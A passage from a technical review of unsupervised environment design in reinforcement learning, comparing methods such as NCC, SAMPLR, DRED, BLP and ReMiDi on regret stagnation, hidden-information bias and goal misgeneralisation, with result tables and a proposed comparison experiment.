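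Their convergence theorem makes several further assumptions. The set of levels is finite and fixed, episodes have a maximum length, and states and rewards are bounded. The policy must change smoothly with its parameters and keep some randomness in its actions. The score must make the game zero-sum, as regret and negative return do. If the adversary also learns fast enough relative to the agent, then for any ε > 0 some policy found during training is ε-stationary. This means that, once the adversary has responded optimally, the slope of the agent's objective is smaller than ε. Up to constant factors, the number of iterations needed is

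Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε⁴)

Here Δ is the initial distance from the optimum, and ℓ limits how sharply the objective's slope can change.

This improves on guarantees that hold only at equilibrium. But a stationary policy may be only locally optimal, and the theorem covers the best policy found during training, not necessarily the last. The required learning rate can also be tiny. Since ℓ includes the term α/ξ, it is at least 200 with 4,000 levels and α = 0.05. The theorem's learning rate for the agent, α²/ℓ³ up to a constant, is then below one billionth, while the maze experiments used 0.001.

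### What the practical version drops

Monette and colleagues relax most of these conditions in practice because doing so improves performance:

| | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Set of levels | Fixed | New levels usually replace low-scoring ones |
| Policy update | One plain gradient step | PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adaptive optimiser |
| Score | Regret or negative return | Also learnability and positive value loss |
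| Entropy weight α | Positive | 0.05 in mazes, 0 in XLand-Minigrid, shrinking from 0.05 in Craftax |
| Minimum probability ξ | Positive | No value listed |

How levels are replaced in the buffer matters most for stagnation. Entropy and a minimum probability protect only the levels still in it. If T-mazes with different boundaries keep scoring highest, they can push out the ordinary mazes and fill all 4,000 places.

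For tasks that don't end in simple success or failure, Monette and colleagues generalise learnability, starting from the standard deviation of the agent's returns on a level. But in several domains, returns also varied widely on levels where the agent did very badly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation by a bell curve centred on the average return across the buffer, which lowers the score of unusually easy or hard levels. Returns have a standard deviation of 1 in a T-maze and at most 0.45 in an ordinary maze, so this score can still favour T-mazes when the average return in the buffer is close to zero.

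NCC was tested on three benchmarks with ten seeds each. In mazes with 60 walls, NCC with exact regret improved on earlier methods and was clearly the best on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC succeeded considerably more often than earlier methods, but only with learnability as the score. In Craftax, a complex survival game, NCC with the generalised score beat PLR with MaxMC and performed about as well as SFL with the same score. A fixed buffer worked better in Craftax, perhaps because the random training levels came from the same distribution as the test levels.

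These results support NCC as a training method, but they do not isolate the effect of keeping every level in training. The largest improvement came in XLand-Minigrid, where the entropy weight was zero.

### Correcting towards a known distribution

Mixing in a small share r of realistic levels does not make the agent use everything the designer knows. If the goal is on the left in 90% of T-mazes in deployment, an agent trained with a small r still goes left or right with equal probability. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies the wider problem of a curriculum that changes how often hidden facts take each value. A driving agent trained mostly on icy roads may learn to drive slowly in fair weather, because it cannot see black ice and has learned to expect it.

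One remedy is to draw the hidden facts from their true distribution and let the adversary choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. Its drawback is that the agent rarely practises on ice if ice is rare. Their own method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the adversary choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each training step:

1. The agent chooses an action from its history on the adversary's level.
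2. A belief model works out how likely each setting of the hidden facts is, given that history and the true distribution.
3. A second simulator copies the car's physical state, draws hidden facts from that belief and carries out the action.
4. The agent learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator.

The agent therefore visits the situations the adversary selects, but their consequences occur as often as they would in reality. It can reasonably expect more ice after sliding repeatedly, but should expect little on a road with no sign of ice.

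Jiang and colleagues prove that if the agent is within ε of the best corrected return on the adversary's highest-regret levels, it is within ε on every level possible under the true distribution, including rare ones. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees this only on average.

Their first experiment required the agent to cross up to eight rooms and then eat an apple or a banana, without knowing which fruit was correct. A correct apple was worth 3 and a correct banana 10, and the apple was correct 70% of the time. Always choosing the banana was therefore best, since it returned 3 on average, against 2.1 for the apple. Domain randomisation levelled off at an average return of about 1 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. Robust PLR did worst because its curriculum kept switching which fruit was correct. Naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR when the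 hidden fact affects only the final reward, solved more complex layouts and learned to choose the banana.

Robust PLR failed partly because it did not converge to an exact minimax regret policy. Such a policy would choose the banana with probability 10/13, for an average return of about 2.8 if it always reached the fruit.

The second experiment used car racing with invisible black ice. In training, about 6% of track tiles were icy on average. The table shows average returns on Formula 1 tracks, with standard errors over ten runs:

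| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under normal conditions and did much better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR trained the agent on too little ice, the opposite of what happened in the example of the overcautious driver. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret.

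SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden facts and a simulator that can return to any exact state. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the research group behind DRED, adds that the designer must be able to tell which parameters change the right behaviour. It describes the simulator requirement as reasonable but the other two as rarely practical.

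Beukman and colleagues object to another of SAMPLR's assumptions, that the adversary's distribution over levels has the same support as the true one. A regret-maximising adversary may choose only levels with irreducible regret, and SAMPLR cannot correct how the agent behaves on levels it never visits.

This objection affects the proof of the guarantee, which requires that no level have a larger shortfall in corrected return than the levels the adversary selects. That would hold if the adversary measured regret against the best policy for the corrected return. In T-mazes with the goal equally often on each side, both directions have the same corrected return, so the shortfall would be zero and the adversary would select ordinary mazes instead. Ordinary regret would keep it on the T-mazes, because the benchmark policy is given the goal's location. Positive value loss does not solve this either,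 because the simulated rewards still vary at random.

### Learning the distribution from examples

Designers often have examples of realistic levels but no formula for their distribution. *DRED* (data-regularised environment design; Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model on such examples. The test used 512 grid-world levels in which green moss tended to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it. An agent that sees only the adjacent tiles should learn to follow the moss. A generator that ignores this pattern can place lava near the goal and so teach the opposite behaviour.

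DRED uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each level into a short code and reconstruct the level from it. DRED creates a new level by decoding a point between the codes of two original levels. It adds the new level to the buffer if the agent solves it at least once and the level's value loss, the average error in the agent's predictions of its return, is high enough. Training starts with the original levels alone and gradually shifts towards the whole buffer. A fixed share of training always goes to original levels that the agent has not practised on recently, so none of them drops out permanently.

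On 2,048 new levels from the same distribution, DRED achieved 1.2 times the return of the next-best method. It solved twice as many levels as the runner-up in a set of 448 unusual levels that fitted the same pattern, and three times as many when levels were nine times larger in area. Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly even on the 512 original levels.

An ablation supports the emphasis on original levels. Garcin and colleagues started ACCEL's buffer with the original levels, but its random edits soon moved training away from them. Adding DRED's gradual schedule to the same edits produced an agent that beat every method except full DRED.

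DRED has no minimax regret guarantee, and it depends on a representative sample. If a certain kind of level makes up one in 1,000 realistic levels, a sample of 512 has about a 60% chance of containing none. The generator may still produce similar levels, as the results on unusual levels suggest, but it is not guaranteed to.

Beukman and colleagues do not extend their objection about support to DRED. In principle, value loss could favour T-mazes under DRED too, because the agent predicts 0 in them and is always wrong by 1. The fixed share would keep any ordinary mazes from the original sample in training, but generated ones could be dropped from the buffer.

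### Rare levels and mistaken weights

A level with positive probability may still appear too rarely for the agent to learn it. If r is 0.1 and P includes a level once in 1,000 draws, the fixed share produces that level once in 10,000 episodes. An agent within 0.0001 of the best value of the mixed objective could still have an avoidable regret of 1 there. When the levels are a mix of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, a small r also means that the agent still trains mostly on T-mazes from which it has nothing more to learn.

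The usual reply is that the adversary still looks for any level with regret above v, so P has to cover only smaller weaknesses. This reply is strong when v is small. But when v is large, as in the T-maze game, the agent can fail completely on ordinary mazes without its regret exceeding v, so it depends on P to cover those mazes.

The designer may also choose P badly. Gilewicz and colleagues compared two fixed distributions for training four-legged robots. One drew terrain features uniformly from their full range, which produced mostly unsolvable levels for four of the five robots. The other first chose a random difficulty for each level and scaled the features down to match. On structured terrain unseen in training, the second raised success from 30% to 43% for the Go1 robot and from 22% to 34% for Barkour. Uniform sampling was not among the best methods for any robot or set of test levels.

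A poor choice of P does limited damage when r is small, because the largest regret stays at or near v. But it can still miss improvements that BLP would achieve without the designer having to choose P, as on level 2 of the six-level game.

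## Where the answers disagree and what the evidence decides

Every published demonstration of regret stagnation uses levels that researchers built to cause it. Beukman and colleagues concede that the problem mostly did not affect earlier benchmarks, but they expect it to matter more as regret estimates improve and as UED moves to more complex environments, which leave more room for irreducible regret. How much a designer should give up to fix regret stagnation depends on whether they are right.

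### How often stagnation occurs in practice

MaxMC already ranks T-mazes above unsolved ordinary mazes. This counts against the forecast about better estimates, which assumes that today's crude ones protect the agent. An exact score would raise an unsolved ordinary maze from 0 to 0.9 and leave a T-maze at 1, so better estimates could narrow the gap, although the T-maze would still rank first.

Partial observability does not always lead to stagnation. The four-legged robots of Gilewicz and colleagues cannot see the terrain, and only the network that predicts their returns during training receives a scan of the ground. A blind robot cannot choose the best gait for stairs before it touches them, so some of its regret is probably irreducible. Yet at a quarter of full difficulty, robust PLR raised success over domain randomisation on the same terrain from 34.9% to 45.9% for the Go1 robot and from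 20.9% to 33.5% for Barkour, with no clear gain for the other three robots. If levels with irreducible regret had taken over training, robust PLR should have done worse than domain randomisation. This evidence is only indirect, because robust PLR used positive value loss instead of exact regret, and success rates don't show how much of the regret was irreducible.

A level can also keep a high score because it is currently too hard for the agent. Yuan and colleagues argue that PAIRED tends to select levels beyond what the agent can currently learn. BLP would be the wrong remedy in such cases, since it could lock in the agent's behaviour on a level it might master later.

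Three training systems from 2026 show how far current practice is from the conditions that cause stagnation. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both levels and policies as Python programs. Its adversary keeps the candidate level on which the current mixture of policies has the lowest return, and the paper leaves regret to future work. In two of its three test domains, a maze and a 2D navigation task, the policy sees the whole state, so hidden information cannot cause a shortfall. The third, simulated city driving, is partially observable, and a return-minimising adversary could stagnate there too. If a T-maze gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, guessing which way to turn yields an average return of 0.5, so the adversary would choose T-mazes once the agent solved everything else more than half the time.

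*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, in which a language model writes new levels for the survival game Craftax. DiCode scores levels by learnability, gives the agent each level's goal, and reserves 20% of training for the original game. Its agents achieved a mean return 17% higher than the strongest baseline's. However, the paper reports that without a bonus for reaching a level's goal, agents ignored the goal and collected easy rewards, so the scores did not show the language model whether a level was too hard or its goal had been ignored. Levels that the agent could have learned therefore received low scores, which is the reverse of stagnation.

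DiCode could also give a high score to a level from which the agent has nothing left to learn. Each level draws a new layout every episode, and DiCode checks that the code runs but not that the goal is always reachable. If the goal were unreachable in 30% of layouts, an agent that had mastered the level would succeed 70% of the time, and the level's learnability would stay at 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25.

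PATH, the method in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026), makes levels harder through small edits or parameter changes, without a language model, and moves on once the agent's return passes a threshold. Its first stage drops any level that the agent has practised a set number of times without reaching the threshold, which would remove a T-maze. The second stage favours levels with high positive value loss, and the published outline of the algorithm includes no such limit for this stage. A T-maze could then stay in the buffer indefinitely, since the agent's average return on it never reaches the threshold and its score never falls. PATH relies on the assumption that the agent can learn any level within a fixed amount of practice once it has mastered the one before, which would rule this out.

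This evidence does not show irreducible regret dominating training in an ordinary task, but it does not include measurements of irreducible regret either. A researcher could estimate it by freezing the adversary's distribution at intervals and training a copy of the agent on each frozen distribution until regret stops falling. Dividing the copy's final regret by its initial regret would give an upper estimate of the irreducible share. No published study appears to have done this.

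### Whether refinement prevents goal misgeneralisation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a lexicographic refinement could repair the guarantee under partial observability. They do not prove this, but the refinement theorem of Beukman and colleagues supports a partial version of the claim.

Suppose that a share q of deployment levels look like levels with irreducible regret. On the rest, suppose that one policy can be optimal everywhere without changing its behaviour on the lookalikes. An exact BLP policy then has no regret on the distinguishable levels. If one of them still had regret when an adversary sampled it, the agent could remove that regret at no cost elsewhere, so the round would not be at equilibrium. Regret on the lookalikes is at most v, which gives

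shortfall on D ≤ qv − Irr(D)

Plain minimax regret guarantees only v − Irr(D). The improvement is greatest when q is zero, as when the mouse meets only mazes with visible cheese. If every deployment level looks like the room with two identical doors, q is 1 and the bound is no better than that of plain minimax regret.

BLP can fail completely when q is 1. Suppose that the mouse can reach either door by two equally short routes, one along the walls and one through the middle of the room. In a third level, both doors are empty, and cheese worth 0.4 lies in the middle, out of sight from the start and from the walls. The mouse picks a door by coin flip in every level:

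| Route | Regret, prize on left | Regret, prize on right | Regret, cheese in middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the walls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Through the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both policies achieve minimax regret. If the first round ends with a mouse that keeps to the walls, BLP makes that behavior permanent before any adversary chooses the third level. The mouse then never finds the cheese, even if every deployment level contains it. Under leximin regret, the mouse would take the route through the middle.

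Leximin regret also has a limit, because if the cheese lay only on the middle route to the left door, the mouse would find it only half the time. As in the third T-maze, no refinement can avoid this loss and keep the original worst-case guarantee.

No one appears to have proved that a refinement prevents goal misgeneralisation, or tested whether it does. The agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues see the whole grid, so a refinement would have nothing to improve in those tasks. Beukman and colleagues test whether agents succeed, but their tests include no proxy goal for agents to pursue instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that nobody has studied learnability for this purpose, though it may help if it leads agents to practise on levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one.

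### The next worst case or an average

BLP and leximin regret select among minimax regret policies by comparing their next-worst regrets. If training instead includes a small share of levels from a fixed distribution P, the selection depends on average regret under P. The two approaches often agree. In a table from Beukman and colleagues, two actions have regrets of (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) across three possible states, so they tie at a maximum of 2. If the agent must choose one outright, leximin regret selects the second, because its lowest regret is 0 and the first action's is 1, while their two highest regrets are the same. A uniform average also favours the second, whose mean regret is 1 compared with 1.33 for the first. The average favours the first action only if the third state is more than twice as likely as the second.

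The six-level game shows what each approach assumes. The table gives average regret on the two levels that share the first observation, for different deployment mixtures:

| Share of level 1 in deployment | Next worst case | Average, P uniform | Average, P weighted heavily to level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.175 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.529 |
| 87.5% | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 95% | 0.175 | 0.19 | 0.104 |
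| 100% | 0.175 | 0.2 | 0.057 |

Comparing next-worst cases gives the same result whatever the mixture, so the designer doesn't need to know how common each level is. A uniform P does better for most mixtures and at worst raises regret by 0.025. A heavily weighted P lowers regret by at most 0.118 if the designer is right about level 1, but can raise it by 0.825 if not.

The average is therefore the better choice when the designer knows roughly where the agent will be deployed, as in DiCode, which aims to train an agent for one particular game. If the agent could end up mostly on any one level, the next worst case is safer. A uniform P is a reasonable compromise, but it is uniform only over the levels that the generator produces, so a kind of level produced a hundred times as often as another gets a hundred times the weight.

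The robot benchmark suggests that the choice of P matters more than the choice between an average and a worst case. On four of the five robots, every method in the leading group on the hardest quarter of random levels was also in the leading group on average. But on three robots, the method that led on random terrain did not lead on structured terrain unseen in training. For Go1, Gilewicz and colleagues found that training on random easy terrain and training on a curriculum of rising difficulty gave almost the same success rates on random levels (61.6% and 62.3%) but different rates on the unseen terrain (38.6% and 45.8%). So a good average over the generator's levels can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

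### The cheapest repair

No published study appears to compare ReMiDi with learnability sampling or simple mixing at equal compute. Beukman and colleagues compared it only with two forms of robust PLR, and Gilewicz and colleagues did not include it among the 14 curricula they benchmarked.

A rough calculation shows when ReMiDi could be worth its cost. Let f be the share of the generator's levels on which the agent can still learn, and let c be the cost of a ReMiDi update relative to one of domain randomisation. Domain randomisation needs 1/f updates to get the equivalent of one update on useful levels. Once ReMiDi has excluded the levels with irreducible regret, it needs about one. ReMiDi is therefore cheaper if

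c < 1/f

In the T-maze experiment, half of the levels were useful (f = 1/2), so a ReMiDi update had to use less than twice as much compute as the update it is compared with. If only 1% of levels were useful, it could use up to 100 times as much. ReMiDi's overlap test can raise this ratio, c, to several hundred when compute is counted in simulator steps, although the extra steps may take little time on a graphics processor. The calculation leaves out the benefit of choosing among useful levels and the time ReMiDi spends on its first buffer.

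Efficiency is not the only consideration, because a method can teach ordinary mazes and still lose the coin flip that protects the agent in T-mazes. If half the generated levels are T-mazes, the earlier analysis predicts the following:

| Method | Training on ordinary mazes | Incentive to keep the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR, exact regret | Almost none | Yes |
| Robust PLR plus 10% random levels | About 5% | Yes |
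| Robust PLR plus 80% random levels | About 40% | Yes |
| SFL, half random levels | About 25% | No |
| Domain randomisation | 50% | No |
| ReMiDi, after the first buffer | Almost all | No |

The 80% mixture looks like the strongest simple alternative to ReMiDi. An 80% share could weaken the worst-case guarantee in other games, but not here, because the two T-mazes are equally common. Unless useful levels are rare, a designer has little reason to try ReMiDi before such a mixture.

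### An experiment to compare them

A fair test would include tasks on which each method should struggle:

| Level set | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes only | The cost of a repair when there is little to repair |
| T-mazes plus 50%, 10% or 1% ordinary mazes | Whether ReMiDi gains an advantage as useful levels become rarer |
| The same mixtures, with 10,000 visible wall patterns in the T-mazes | Whether irrelevant differences defeat ReMiDi's overlap test |
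| Visible and hidden levers, with 2 or 64 options | Whether learnability fails when guesses often succeed |
| Rooms with two doors, plus mazes with the cheese in the corner 99% of the time | Whether a repair prevents goal misgeneralisation |

The last set should also include the room with cheese in the middle, where BLP can fail.

The experiment would test the six methods in the table of predictions. Robust PLR, its mixtures and ReMiDi should each run twice, once with exact regret and once with MaxMC, because exact regret is rarely available outside simple tasks. SFL would use learnability, and domain randomisation needs no score.

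The result may depend on what counts as compute, so the experiment needs three budgets. The first would give every method 30,000 policy updates, as in the original maze experiments. The second would fix the total number of simulator steps, including those for scoring levels and checking overlap. The third would fix running time on the same hardware. In the robot benchmark, for example, the replay methods used a fifth to a quarter of their steps for scoring without training. PAIRED nominally had the same budget as the other methods, but its second agent wasn't counted, so it ran twice as many simulator steps and took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long.

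Each method should also have the same opportunity for tuning. Beukman and colleagues chose robust PLR's settings from 32 combinations based on results on the evaluation mazes. In a new comparison, researchers should tune each method separately, on mazes that are not in the final test. Twenty random seeds per method would be a reasonable minimum. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 20 seeds would give the difference between two methods' mean success rates a standard error of about 3 points.

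The experiment should measure:

- success on new ordinary mazes, on average and on the hardest quarter
- the probability of turning left in a T-maze, read directly from the policy
- regret on the levels in ReMiDi's earlier buffers at the end of training
- how often the mouse reaches the cheese when it is away from the corner
- the irreducible share of regret on each method's chosen levels, from the freezing test described above

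Measuring success on the hardest quarter of levels requires one set of attempts to rank the levels and another to score them. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 levels, a true success rate of 50% on each and four attempts per level, using the same attempts for both would give a measured success rate of 19% on the hardest quarter instead of 50%.

For the T-maze mixtures, two methods would count as giving the same result if both solved 90% of new ordinary mazes and kept their largest regret in T-mazes at or below 1.1, which means turning left between 45% and 55% of the time. The most efficient method would be the one that met both conditions first and still met them when training ended.
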